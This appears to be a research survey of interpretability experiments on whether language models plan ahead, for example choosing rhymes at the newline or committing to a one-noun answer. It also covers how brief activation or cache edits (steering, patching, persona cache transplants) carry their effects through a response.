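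In Gemma 2 9B, the heads attend to the source word and the newline from every position in the second line, but they contribute significantly to the prediction only at some positions, usually towards the end. The rest of the network determines when the rhyme matters, whereas in Qwen3 the approaching end of the line seems to redirect attention. Judged only by where its heads attend, Gemma 2 9B would appear to use the rhyme throughout the line. These four examples all come from one model, so they don't show how common this arrangement is.

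Smaller models may not prepare for the rhyme at all. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which completed it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as planning only if it promoted a later word and suppressing it removed that word, changed the next token and changed the words in between. No group of features met these conditions. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, where cues for the sound combined with cues for compulsion from "had to grab".

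The conditions are strict, and a plan that did not affect the next token would fail them. But when the same model wrote code to sort pairs by their second element, a feature for the later "1" in the index met them. Jacopin likewise concludes that the small open models in those tests choose the rhyme only as they write it.

### Where is a short answer planned?

Maar and colleagues also applied their method to questions with one-noun answers. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart" or "elephant" and "whale", and calculated steering vectors from 13 questions about each noun. They then steered at the last word of the question, at the question mark or at the line break after it. The cue "Answer:" came between these positions and the model's response.

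In all 23 models, steering changed the article as well as the noun. Steering from "eye" towards "heart" made "an" less common and "a" more common. Maar and colleagues take this as evidence of backward planning, because the article comes before the planned noun. Steering always worked best in the middle layers of the network, and usually at the last word of the question. For Llama and Qwen models, it worked best at the question mark when the question could plausibly have either answer.

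Some of the change in the noun may come from the article the model has already written, since after "a" it is much less likely to continue with "eye". When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong article, even the best models gave the intended noun only 30% to 40% of the time. To separate the article's effect from steering's direct effect on the noun, one would have to keep the article fixed and measure the noun with and without steering.

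When a question clearly pointed to one noun, steering toward the other noun produced it much less often than asking about it directly did. Maar and colleagues suggest that the plan for an answer is "probably distributed across positions and layers", so editing one place captures only part of it. That is plausible, but recomputing the plan would give the same result, because the words that point to "eye" are still in the prompt and later positions can derive the answer from them again. The steering vector may also represent the nouns poorly. Editing several positions together, or blocking attention to the question after the edit, would help decide between these explanations.

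A smaller experiment on Gemma 3 27B does separate activations from text. The prompts take the form "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer begins "Now there". Maar and colleagues steered the activations at the question mark from questions with the answer 3 towards questions with the answer 1. For the keys prompt, the model then wrote "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. The effect was unusually strong for this prompt. Across all the test questions with the answer 3, steering changed the number in only 9% of cases.

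When they instead added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never wrote "1". The wrong verb alone was therefore not enough to change the number, and the edit must have contributed through activations. This control might come out differently in another model, since in Hanna and Ameisen's version of the task, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B tended to write "1" after a wrongly supplied "is", while smaller Qwen3 models still gave the correct number.

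## Why do some edits at the newline vanish before the rhyme?

In Gemma-3-27B, a rhyme inserted at the newline usually appears at the end of the line. Smaller models can respond strongly to an edit in the same place and still end the line much as they would have without it. Jacopin documented this in a test of four open models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 0.6B and Qwen3 1.7B.

These are base models, trained only to continue text. Gemma 2 2B never rhymes when given a single line, so Jacopin used four-line poems whose earlier lines establish that the text rhymes. In one poem, the third line is "She wandered in the dark about," and the natural rhymes are words like "doubt". The edit suppresses transcoder features for "-out" and injects a feature for "around". Jacopin found features that raise the score of a particular word by comparing each feature's output vector with the vector for every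 word in the vocabulary.

### The edit changes the next word and little else

In the main test, the prompt ended at the newline after the third line, and the model wrote the fourth line with the edit applied at that newline. The whole experiment produced 8,640 lines. The table compares unedited lines with lines written while the "natural" features were suppressed and the new one was injected.

| Model and transcoder size | Injected word | Lines per condition | Opens with injected word (unedited / edited) | Ends in injected rhyme (unedited / edited) | Ends in original rhyme (unedited / edited) |
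|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, 426,000 features | around | 720 | 0 / 703 | 21 / 38 | 220 / 188 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 2.5 million features | can | 720 | 0 / 366 | 0 / 0 | 220 / 244 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 524,000 features | that | 540 | 1 / 470 | 0 / 4 | 61 / 70 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16,000 features per layer | myself | 180 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 | 7 / 3 |

A typical edited line is "Around the beach he soon found out." It opens with the injected word but still ends, about six words later, with a word that fits the poem's rhyme scheme.

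The effect seems to stop after the first word rather than fade gradually along the line. With the larger Gemma transcoder, "can" opened about half of the edited lines. Of the other 354 lines, only 4 (about 1%) contained "can", the same share as in unedited lines. If the newline had kept promoting "can", the word should have appeared later in more of these lines.

The Qwen3 result is weak evidence about how far an edit reaches, because the edit barely changed even the first word. Qwen3 also rhymed in only 4% of its unedited lines, and the test could not detect a redirect rate below 5%. Llama rhymed in 11% of its unedited lines and Gemma in 31%. If these two models followed a plan only as reliably as they normally rhyme, an edit would redirect far fewer of their lines than the 70% reported for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but still enough for Jacopin's test to detect.

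Jacopin also measured the effect with the text held fixed. The model first wrote a line without any edit. Jacopin then kept those words, applied the edit at one position at a time, and recorded the probability of the injected word as the last word. Because the text was fixed, the edit could change this probability only through the model's activations. In all 36 runs, the edit worked best somewhere inside the fourth line. With the smaller Gemma transcoder, the median probability of "around" was 0.88 with the edit at the best position and 0.00007 with it at the newline. The newline probability was always within about 25% of the background level for the same run, so there was no sign of even an effect too weak to change the word.

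### Why a strong edit can have such a short reach

Jacopin's program re-applies the edit at the newline for each new token, so the edit is still there when the model writes the last word. The program never edits the positions of the generated words, which makes this a repeated single-position edit rather than a persistent one. A program with a key-value cache should give the same result, though Jacopin recommends checking this.

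An edit at the newline can raise a word's score directly only while the model is choosing the first word of the next line, because the newline is then the last position. For later words, attention has to retrieve the edit from the newline. Jacopin chose the "around" feature because it promotes "around" at the output, but that does not guarantee that any attention head at a later position will read it. The edit is therefore ordinary next-word steering for the first word and tests for a stored plan only in the words after it.

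Steering next to the rhyme works for the same reason. In another set of experiments, the prompt ended just before the rhyme in the fourth line, after "And found a hidden passage". Edits at the final token raised the probability of "around" from 0.00000005 to 0.48 in Gemma, and the probability of "that" to 0.85 in Llama. The same edits at any of the three newlines in the prompt did nothing. In the five Qwen3 combinations, the probability never exceeded 0.009 at any position.

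Jacopin found that random edits also have most of their effect at the position where the injected feature's effect peaks, so a sharp peak there is not by itself evidence of a planning site. In three of the combinations, Jacopin replaced the injected feature with ten random features from the same layer and then with ten random directions of the same length. Each random feature promotes its own word, and the effect on that word peaked at the final position for all ten features in Gemma, nine in Llama and six in Qwen3. The remaining features had no peak at any position.

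The size of the peak does depend on the feature. The chosen features raised the probability of their words to 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama, while no random feature raised its own word above 0.003. In Qwen3, the chosen feature was only four times as strong as the best random one, and Jacopin does not count that case as evidence for the feature.

In one control, the strongest "-out" feature, injected in layer 16 of Gemma's 26 layers, still had its greatest effect at the final position, although nine later layers could have carried its effect there from other positions. This peak disappeared in a second control, when Jacopin gave the network random weights or shuffled the trained ones, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

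### When a repeated word looks like a new rhyme

With the smaller Gemma transcoder, the number of lines ending in the injected rhyme rose from 21 to 38 (p = 0.03). This small increase may not mean that the edit redirected the rhyme, because the edit also put "around" at the front of nearly every line, and a line that opens with "around" and repeats it at the end counts as a success. Jacopin therefore recounted the lines under stricter rules. The table gives the original count, then three of the recounts.

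| Which lines count as redirected | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Last word has the "-ound" rhyme | 21 | 38 |
| As above, and the last word is not "around" | 17 | 23 |
| Last word has the "-ound" rhyme, and "around" does not come before it | 20 | 4 |
| Last word has the "-ound" rhyme, and "around" is nowhere in the line | 17 | 0 |

Without the lines that end in "around" itself, the increase is small enough to be chance (p = 0.42). Under the two strictest rules in the table, the effect reverses. Because "about" and "around" share a vowel, the unedited model sometimes writes lines such as "Her father was nowhere to be found," but the edited model writes no such line without "around" in it.

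The reversal does not really support Jacopin's conclusion that steering removes redirects the model would have produced by itself. Because 703 of the 720 edited lines contain "around", only 17 could meet the strictest rule. About 2.4% of unedited lines meet it, which would be less than half a line out of 17, so zero is the expected count if the edit had no effect on rhyme. The second row is a fairer comparison, and the edit makes no clear difference there.

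Jacopin devised the recount after seeing the results and calls it exploratory. It still reveals a problem for any steering experiment in which the injected word can meet the measure of success even if the intended mechanism plays no part.

### Replacing the newline's whole state

All of these edits rely on features that Jacopin selected, and the selection could have missed the ones that carry a plan. Activation patching avoids this problem because it needs no transcoder.

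For this test, Jacopin used pairs of poems that differ only in the last word of the third line. That line begins a new couplet, so the differing word alone determines how the fourth line should rhyme. Jacopin ran Gemma 2 2B on one poem, saved its vectors at the newline in every layer, and used them to replace the newline's vectors in the other poem. The model then wrote the fourth line. Seven pairings, with three random seeds per pairing and 60 lines per seed, gave 1,260 lines with the patch and 1,260 without.

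The new rhyme appeared in 11 patched lines and 4 unpatched ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12). When one layer was patched at a time, it appeared in 10 lines. The experiment could have detected an effect if patching had switched the rhyme in as few as 1.4% of lines. The model followed the poem's own rhyme in 28% of unpatched lines, so if it took the rhyme entirely from the newline, the new rhyme should appear in roughly 28% of patched lines, twenty times the detection limit. The patched lines kept the original rhyme slightly more often than the unpatched ones.

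The patch did insert different information. The newline vectors from two paired poems had a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction. The poems differ in only one word, so the difference between the vectors must come from that word. With the patch, 33 lines opened with the other poem's source word, compared with 4 without it. Gemma 2 2B therefore has information at the newline about how the previous line ended, and this information can affect the next word, but it has no detectable effect on the rhyme.

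Three controls support the result:

- Replacing the newline's state with an identical copy changed nothing in any of the 42 runs.
- A patch from a poem whose third line ended in a word with the same rhyme left the rhyming rate roughly where it was, at 114 of 420 lines compared with 136.
- Patching a position before the differing word, where the paired poems have identical states, left the count at exactly 136. An earlier version of the program failed this check, which led Jacopin to a real error in it.

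The controls do not include a patch at the source word, which could have shown that the rhyme in these poems can be redirected at all. Ma and Rui compared patches at the source word and the newline in other small models. In Llama-3 1B, patching at the source word often changed the rhyme, while patching at the newline almost never did.

Jacopin's patching result also comes from only one model. Llama 3.2 1B rhymed in at most 8% of lines on poems of this form, too few to detect a redirect. Ma and Rui's figures extend the conclusion to Llama, but they are weaker evidence for the small Qwen3 models, where patching the source word also had little effect.

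### How the last token came to be called a planning site

Jacopin's own earlier work confused a planning site with a position where edits have a large effect. In April, Jacopin (2026) reported in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* that the planning site found in Haiku also existed in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The paper uses "prolepsis" to mean a commitment that a model makes early and does not reverse in later layers. The evidence was the peak described above. Injecting "around" worked at only one position in the prompt, where it raised the word's probability to 0.457.

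In the small models, the edit worked only at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the word to be predicted. Jacopin corrected the claim in a note added in July. The small models reproduce the finding that an edit works at only one position, but the same edit at the newline has no effect. The revised paper calls the last token a "commitment site".

The revised paper keeps parts of the older comparison. One table lists steering success as 70% in Haiku, 52.2% in Gemma and 77.7% in Llama, but these figures do not measure the same ability. The Haiku figure is the share of injections after which a newly composed line ended with the injected word. The other two are probabilities of the next word in selected cases, with the edit made right beside the output.

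"Commitment" may be too strong a word. To test whether later layers could reverse the choice, Jacopin injected "around" from layer 22 upward and then added a feature for "back" in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength. The probability of "around" rose slightly, to 0.509, and that of "back" stayed near 0.00001. But the "around" edit was still active in layers 23 to 25, so the test does not show that later layers would be unable to reverse a choice the model made without an edit.

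In the April paper, Jacopin also measured how strongly attention heads at the last position attend to what the paper again calls the planning site. In this experiment, though, the paper describes that site as the position of the rhyme word, and the token count fits "about" at the end of the third line. Before any edit, one head in layer 17 gave this position 49% of its attention, and one in layer 21 gave it 32%. We would expect this if Gemma 2 2B looked up the source word just before writing the rhyme. But the measurement comes from a single prompt, and attention weights don't show what the heads copied.

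### Scale, an invisible plan, or a late choice?

One of the three explanations Jacopin considers for the missing effect is scale. Jacopin estimates that Haiku is a hundred to a thousand times the size of the tested models, and smaller models may not store a rhyme at the newline. Hanna and Ameisen's finding that planning grows with scale in Qwen3 fits this explanation, although they did not find it moving to the newline. Maar and colleagues' successful newline steering in Gemma 2 9B fits too, since that model is from the same generation as Jacopin's Gemma model and has over three times as many parameters. However, Llama-3 70B hardly responds to a newline patch, so size may be necessary but not sufficient. Jacopin's experiments stop at 2.6 billion parameters, so they cannot locate a threshold.

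Another possibility is that the models have a plan that the tools failed to detect. To test this, Jacopin checked every active feature at the newlines, including those not used for steering. Features that point to the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line. In Gemma, they made up 0% of the active features at the newlines and 0.28% at the mid-line positions. Jacopin checked only one prompt per combination and identified these features only by the words they promote, so the check could miss a plan in a more abstract form.

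The April paper shows how easily such a search can fail. It tried six methods without transcoder steering, including a form of patching, and none produced the target word. The first version concluded that a transcoder was needed to see the plan. But the tests counted only cases where the target became the most probable word, and Maar and colleagues had already changed the rhyme in 23 models with simple average differences, mostly by steering at the source word. The revised paper limits its claim to the six methods it tried.

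The later patching test removes most of this doubt for Gemma 2 2B because it replaced everything at the newline, whatever form a plan there might take. The model could still keep copies of a plan at several positions, and only changing those positions together would reveal them.

The remaining explanation is that the models choose the rhyme only when they have to write it. This is the simplest account of the results, and Jacopin presented it as a finding in an earlier version of the paper. After reviewers objected, Jacopin withdrew the claim because it rested only on not finding a plan, and now says only that the tests did not recover one at the newline. The strong effect of steering at the last position doesn't support this explanation, because that is also where random features have their effect.

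The best support for the idea that models choose the rhyme late comes from the source word. Patching at that word changes the rhyme in Llama-3 1B, and heads in Gemma 2 2B attend to it just before the rhyme. The choice may still happen before the last token, though. Even in the 1-billion-parameter models that Maar and colleagues tested, the words leading up to the rhyme already favour it, which is consistent with the model looking up the source word a few words before the end.

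## Can a brief edit govern a whole response, and what carries its effect?

In the small models that Jacopin tested, an edit at the newline changes the next word and little else. But researchers can make a model refuse a request or answer more politely by editing its activations at only a single token. Refusal and politeness affect the whole response rather than one word, so an early edit has more ways to last. The model might keep attending to the edited position, copy the edited information to later positions, or continue the way it began.

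### One token compared with the whole response

Zhu and Zhu compared steering at the last token of the prompt with two longer edits. One covered five tokens: the last of the prompt and the first four the model generated. The other, full steering, covered every token from the end of the prompt to the end of the response.

Zhu and Zhu used four open models: Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. In three of the five tasks, the model had to refuse harmful requests, respond positively or respond politely. In the other two, it had to solve a mathematics problem and give the final answer either inside a box (a common way to typeset answers) or in plain text. Another AI model judged whether each response showed the intended behaviour. To measure how much steering reduced capability, they tested the models on multiple-choice questions from many subjects for the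 first three tasks and checked whether the mathematics was correct for the other two.

Zhu and Zhu computed each steering vector as the average difference between activations at the last prompt token. For the answer formats, they compared the same problems with and without an instruction to use the format. They used 50 separate examples to choose the layer and strength, picking the combination that gave the best control while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered capability score.

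Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control that full steering gave, and it usually damaged capability less. In OLMo 3 7B, longer edits led to somewhat safer responses to harmful requests but more wrong answers to the multiple-choice questions. Making full steering stronger also led to more wrong answers, with little further gain in safety. Full steering gave the strongest control in some settings, so steering the remaining tokens can still help. Zhu and Zhu also tried reducing the strength gradually instead of stopping after a few tokens, but this did not consistently improve on the short edits.

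These behaviours therefore don't need continuous steering. The scores measure only the finished responses, though, and Zhu and Zhu write that their experiments cannot distinguish a lasting internal state from an effect passed on through the generated words.

### A refusal and an answer format

In one of their examples, the prompt is a request for instructions for making a dangerous drug. After an edit at the last prompt token, the model begins with "Sorry" and refuses. The model predicts its first word from the edited position, so the edit can raise the score of "Sorry" directly, much as Jacopin's edit raised the score of "around". A response that opens with "Sorry, I cannot" will almost always continue as a refusal, even in an unedited model. The edit could therefore have directly changed only the first word or two, with the rest of the refusal following from those words.

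The answer formats are more informative because the model has to reason before it states its answer. Zhu and Zhu allowed responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The judge accepted a format only if the response ended with the required line, and ignored any earlier use of the same phrase. The first words of a solution to an algebra problem usually don't reveal whether the answer will be in a box, so there is no obvious counterpart to "Sorry". Short edits still often produced the intended format.

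The plain-text format is the better test. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to put mathematical answers in a box, since a prompt asking for a box worked well and one asking for plain text worked less well. If so, a model in which the edit had faded would probably go back to a box. The effect of the edit must somehow have lasted until the final line.

The edit's effect could still have lasted through the generated text. The model might announce the format in its first sentence, or write its working without mathematical typesetting, which would make a plain final line more natural. If the activations carry the effect instead, they need not contain a plan that the model worked out. The steering vector comes from prompts that included a format instruction, so the edit may make later positions behave as if the instruction were in the prompt. The model would then be using a stored constraint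 on its output that the researchers inserted.

Zhu and Zhu show that, for a single attention head, this comparison with an instruction can be exact. Suppose the head gives the last prompt token $t$ a weight of $a_t$ before normalisation, and would give $a_p$ to an extra instruction token $p$. The tokens' values are $v_t$ and $v_p$. An edit has the same effect on the head as adding the extra token if it changes the weight and value of $t$ to

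$$a'_t = a_t + a_p, \qquad v'_t = \frac{a_t v_t + a_p v_p}{a_t + a_p}.$$

The edited token then receives the attention the two tokens would have received together and supplies the weighted average of their values. A suitable edit exists whenever some direction in the residual stream changes the attention score without changing the value. But different heads may require incompatible edits, and the proof keeps all other activations fixed. The steering vectors Zhu and Zhu used in practice point only partly in the direction this construction gives.

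### What one strong edit can replace

Zhu and Zhu's rule for matching a persistent edit with a stronger edit at one token follows from how a head adds up values. Let $\alpha_i$ be the head's normalised weight on position $i$, and let $W_V$ be the matrix that turns a residual vector into a value. Adding $\lambda r$ to the residual stream at every position in a set $S$ changes the head's output by

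$$\lambda \Big(\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i\Big) W_V r,$$

as long as the weights stay the same. Adding $\beta r$ at position $j$ alone changes it by $\beta \alpha_j W_V r$. The two changes are equal when $\beta = \lambda \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i / \alpha_j$.

Suppose the head gives each of five steered positions 8% of its attention. Five edits of strength 1 change the output by $5 \times 0.08 = 0.4$ times $W_V r$. One edit of strength 5 at one of these positions has the same effect. If the chosen position instead gets only 2% of the attention and the other four share 38%, the single edit must have a strength of 20 to match this.

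The edit also changes the keys, and therefore the attention weights. Let $c = q \cdot W_K r / \sqrt{d}$ be the change in the attention score from adding $r$ once, where $q$ is the query, $W_K$ is the matrix that produces the keys and $d$ is their length. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two of the original values. Zhu and Zhu prove that the two outputs differ by at most

$$\frac{|c|}{4}\Big[D\,(|\lambda| + |\beta|) + (\lambda^2 + \beta^2)\,\lVert W_V r \rVert\Big].$$

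With five equal weights, $\beta = 5\lambda$, so the squared terms add up to $26\lambda^2$. The single strong edit accounts for $25\lambda^2$ of that, so most of the possible error comes from it. If $c$ is zero, the match is exact.

The result assumes that both edits start from the same activations and that the head's query is the same for both. The proof leaves out position encoding and normalisation. In a real response, each edit also changes what higher layers compute, and often which words the model writes. Keeping the query fixed leaves out a persistent edit's direct effect on the position where the model is predicting the next word.

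The matching strength also changes as the response gets longer. For the first generated word, the last prompt token is the only steered position, so $\beta = \lambda$. Once 128 positions have been steered, $\beta$ would have to be $128\lambda$ if attention were spread equally over them, so no single strength can match a persistent edit throughout the response.

The rule worked as an approximation in OLMo 3 7B. When Zhu and Zhu compared one edit with steering at 128 positions, the strength the rule predicted gave the smallest average difference in attention output of all the strengths they tried. For their main experiments, they instead chose strengths by testing behaviour and capability, because matching the attention effects of full steering might also reproduce its damage.

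### Editing the cache once

In the cache-steering method of Belitsky and colleagues, the edit can influence the response, including its first word, only through attention. They edit one prompt token's cached keys and values, then have the model process an unedited neutral token, such as a line break, and predict the first word from there.

To get small models to reason step by step, Belitsky and colleagues calculated the vectors from prompts whose worked examples either included the reasoning or gave only the answer. Averaged over four sets of questions, the single edit lengthened responses from 122 to 291 tokens for Llama 3.2 1B and from 108 to 329 for the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini. Asking the models to think step by step lengthened responses less, to 162 and 211 tokens.

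The effect on accuracy was mixed. Under greedy decoding, the cache edit did better than repeated activation steering in 19 of 24 combinations of model and question set, but in only three of six on school mathematics problems. On those problems, accuracy with the cache edit was less than 1.5 percentage points above or below accuracy without steering. The comparison doesn't isolate the duration of the edit, because cache steering changes every layer and activation steering usually changes one.

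In a small test, Belitsky and colleagues edited the cache of a 360-million-parameter model with vectors from different styles of reasoning and asked it 20 science questions. The responses had the intended structure 95% of the time for numbered steps and 90% for analogies, but only 15% for a less common style that labels each premise and inference.

Later positions can therefore read a change at one prompt token and turn it into a different kind of response. However, in the test of style, the responses that reasoned by analogy all began with "Just like", and the numbered ones with "Step 1". After such an opening, even an unedited model would probably continue in the same style. The edited cache must have produced these first words, but the rest of the response may not depend on it.

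### Vectors made for a brief edit

Zhu and Zhu took their vectors from a standard method and shortened the edit. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, instead trained vectors specifically for editing a few prompt tokens. The model had to work a given concept, such as references to video, into its responses to unrelated requests. Editing the first two and last two tokens of the prompt gave the best balance between expressing the concept and writing a good response.

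The table compares these vectors with vectors trained for use at every token. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines how well a response expresses the concept, how well it follows the instruction and how fluently it reads. Each long prompt contains five solved mathematics problems before the new one, about 1,000 tokens in all.

| Measure | Steering | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
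|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering score, short prompts | Every token | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| | Four prompt tokens | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1.05 |
| Mathematics accuracy | None | 79% | 93% | 97% |
| | Every token | 11% | 9% | 7% |
| | Four prompt tokens | 51% | 68% | 78% |
| Steering score, long prompts | Every token | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| | Four prompt tokens | 0.36 | 0.49 | 1.04 |

On short prompts, the brief edit was slightly better in all three models. It also preserved far more of their ability to solve math problems. Part of the loss in accuracy comes from the task itself. Responses that expressed a programming concept sometimes gave correct code for the calculation instead of the number, and Bao and colleagues counted these as wrong.

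*Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* (Bao, 2026) gives an example of the difference in quality. A small Gemma model was asked about a book while being steered towards the concept of video. It wrote that the book itself incorporates videos when steered at every token, and that the book's ideas often serve as the basis for videos when steered only on the prompt.

The amount of steering explains some of this difference. When Bao and colleagues halved the strength of the full-sequence vector in Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics accuracy rose from 7% to 82%, slightly above the brief edit. But the weaker vector gave much less control. When the prompt told the model to avoid the concept, the steering score was 0.15 with the half-strength vector, 0.71 with the brief edit and 0.91 with the full-strength vector. At full strength, continuous steering is thus better than the brief edit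 at overriding a contrary instruction, which remains in the cache throughout the response.

Long prompts weakened the brief edit's effect in both Gemma models, but not in Qwen2.5-32B. Distance alone probably doesn't explain this, because two of the four edited tokens are still right before the response. The solved problems may draw attention away from the edited tokens, or give the model such a strong example of how to answer that the concept has little influence. Bao and colleagues attribute Qwen's result to its greater size and ability, but they tested only one model from that family, so they can't separate the effect of size from other differences.

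The vectors for the two kinds of steering also point in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity below 0.25. Bao and colleagues warn that a vector made for every token cannot simply be moved to the prompt. A persistent edit can work with a direction that pushes each next word towards the concept, but a brief edit needs one that later attention heads will read and pass on. Jacopin's word-promoting features may have failed at the newline for this reason. Zhu and Zhu's results show that ordinary average differences can still work for some behaviours, perhaps because they calculated the differences at the token they edited.

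### Why a late-layer edit doesn't carry over

The layer of a brief edit matters as much as its position. In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama 3.1 8B to play Nurse Reyes, a terse emergency nurse, then tried to steer it towards Priya, an anxious and apologetic graduate of a coding course. The user always asked why their sourdough starter had died.

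At each generated token, a program measured how far the activation was from the average for Priya and added a correction at layer 24 or 28 of the model's 32 layers. Sun and colleagues compared this injection with what they call the model's own change over the next step:

$$\Delta_{\text{forced}} = h_t^{\text{post}} - h_t^{\text{pre}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{model}} = h_{t+1}^{\text{pre}} - h_t^{\text{post}}.$$

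Here $h_t^{\text{pre}}$ and $h_t^{\text{post}}$ are the activation at step $t$ before and after the injection. In the three settings with large injections, the model's change was 0.98 to 1.00 times the size of the injection and pointed almost directly away from Priya, so the injections did not build up. Sun and colleagues call this "reset dynamics" and describe the model as restoring its original course.

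However, the measurement would give almost the same result if the model did nothing to oppose the injection. The activation at step $t+1$ belongs to a new position, with its own residual stream. Rearranging the definitions gives

$$\Delta_{\text{model}} = \left(h_{t+1}^{\text{pre}} - h_t^{\text{pre}}\right) - \Delta_{\text{forced}}.$$

The bracket is the difference between two neighbouring positions before any injection at either. If it is small compared with the injection, the "model's change" must be nearly equal and opposite to the injection, because the calculation subtracts the injection.

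The bracket could be large only if the injection carried over to the next position. Attention can't carry it there within the same layer, because a vector at layer 28 depends on what earlier positions contained below layer 28, where the injection has changed nothing. The injection can affect the next vector at layer 28 only by changing the word the model writes.

Two other results fit this explanation. With a much weaker injection of 4 units, the ratio was 1.64 and the two changes were less clearly opposed. If neighbouring positions normally differ by about 5 units at right angles to the injection, the expected ratio is about 1.6 for an injection of 4 units and 1.01 for one of 35.5, the largest average in the three strong settings. The ratio was still 1.00 when Sun and colleagues let the model attend only to the system prompt, although the new position could not attend to the edited one and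 so cannot have been reacting to it.

The finding still shows that a late injection doesn't accumulate. Later positions can read an edit at layer 28 only in the layers above it, at most four of the 32. The lower and middle layers, which do much of the computation that determines what the model says, are affected by the edit at later positions only through the words already generated. An edit in a middle layer gives later positions many more layers in which to read and use the information.

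A late edit can still affect the output directly if it is repeated. In a separate pilot, Sun and colleagues added a constant vector at layer 28 at every step. At a moderate strength, the model wrote fluent text in the style of Priya or one of two other characters, and at twice that strength it repeated words. The pilot had only one sample per setting and differed from the main test in the direction of the injection and the method of choosing words. Still, it shows that layer 28 can influence the style of a response even though the injection doesn't carry over from one token to the next.

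### Transplanting another character's cache

Sun and colleagues then edited the cache itself. They first ran the model with Priya's description and saved the keys and values at every step. Next, they ran it with the nurse's description and, after every step, overwrote the cache with the saved version, either in all layers or in one group of layers. They generated ten responses of up to 50 tokens for each setting.

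The table shows how often the responses contained words and phrases typical of Priya, such as "um", "oh no" and "bootcamp". Word variety is the number of different words divided by the total, so a low value indicates repetition. The last two columns measure whether the activation at layer 28 is closer to the average for Priya (positive) or for the nurse (negative).

| Layers replaced | Priya's phrases per 100 words | Word variety | Layer 28, separate runs | Layer 28, identical tokens |
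|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24.8 | 0.65 | +3.96 | +2.83 |
| 1–8 | 0.3 | 0.85 | −1.38 | −1.09 |
| 9–20 | 15.5 | 0.77 | +3.83 | +3.60 |
| 21–31 | 10.5 | 0.39 | +4.09 | +2.42 |

Replacing the middle layers of the cache with Priya's shifted the style towards hers without much repetition. Replacing the early layers had no visible effect, and replacing the late layers made the text very repetitive. The activation at layer 28 moved about as far towards Priya with the late layers as with the middle ones, so this measurement alone would not have shown the difference in the text. Partial transplants in the middle layers had a smaller effect: an equal mix of the two caches produced 3.2 of Priya's phrases per 100 words, and a mix with a quarter of Priya's cache produced 0.6.

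These transplants continue at every step, so they are not brief edits. They also import more than a character, because the saved cache contains the states of words that the model wrote as Priya. The model can read those states even though the words are not in the new response.

To remove this difference, Sun and colleagues ran the model on identical generated tokens, once with each description, and transplanted keys and values between the two runs. The last column shows that the shift at layer 28 remained and was almost unchanged for the middle layers. The shift therefore can't come only from importing another response's words. The cached states for the same words differ according to the character in the prompt, and later positions can use that difference.

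The control doesn't rule out a contribution from the text, because the shared words came from a run with transplants and may sound like Priya. Measuring that contribution would also require the nurse's run on the same words without a transplant, as in the two-by-two design described earlier. The text was more repetitive in this control than in the main experiment, with a word variety of 0.60 for the middle layers.

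All of this evidence comes from one model, one question and one pair of characters. Sun and colleagues chose that pair because the two characters are unusually far apart in the model's activations. The main tests used five or ten samples per setting. In a longer test, with 150 tokens and only three samples, the middle-layer transplant produced Priya's phrases about as often as a prompt describing Priya does. But many of these phrases are hesitations and apologies, which can also become more common when the text breaks down, so Sun and colleagues don't claim to have shown control over the character itself and put more weight on the shift in activations.

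### Hiding a source after later positions have read it

If an early edit influences a late word through activations, the model may have read the edited position only when producing that word, or it may have copied the information into positions in between. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) provides a way to distinguish these possibilities, although its subject is how to update facts in a cache.

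Their prompts give a set of facts and then change some of them. In one example, Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, created the character Abe Sapien, and an update then names a different creator. The researchers ask who employed the creator according to the earlier facts. To answer, the model needs the original link between Abe Sapien and Mignola, even if the company's name is still visible.

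Zhou and colleagues let the model process the whole history, then blocked attention to the outdated facts while it read and answered the question. The model had already processed the text after those facts with the facts visible, so the cached states for that text could contain information from them. In another version, they also recomputed those later states with the outdated facts hidden, keeping every token at its original position. The table shows the share of 600 questions about the earlier facts that each model answered correctly.

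| Model | Everything visible | Old facts hidden afterwards | Later states also rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88% | 74% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86% | 80% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 82% | 45% |

Hiding the old facts after the model had processed them caused a drop of 6 to 15 percentage points. Recomputing the cached states of later tokens caused a further drop of 20 to 41 points. The model had access to the same words when it answered in both cases, so the further drop must come from losing information held in the original states. Moving those states to new positions without recomputing them made almost no difference.

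The copies were not always helpful. When the question was about the current facts, rebuilding the later states raised accuracy from 86% to 94% in Qwen3-4B and from 84% to 96% in Qwen3-32B. Information from the outdated facts had apparently interfered with the new ones.

A simpler task gave a similar result. For example, an early record gives a duration of 12 hours, and a later one changes the number to 18, with an instruction to use the earlier unit. When Zhou and colleagues hid the first record after Qwen3-32B had read it, the model still gave the complete answer in 36 of 60 cases. When they deleted the record and recomputed the rest, it did so in only 3. When they hid just the old number, all 60 answers were complete, since the unit was still visible.

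These copies contain facts from a prompt rather than choices about a response, so they are not evidence of planning. But they show why blocking a suspected source can fail to remove its influence. If the model has already copied a rhyme from the newline into the first few words of the second line, blocking the newline halfway through that line, or restoring its original state after an edit, leaves those copies in place.

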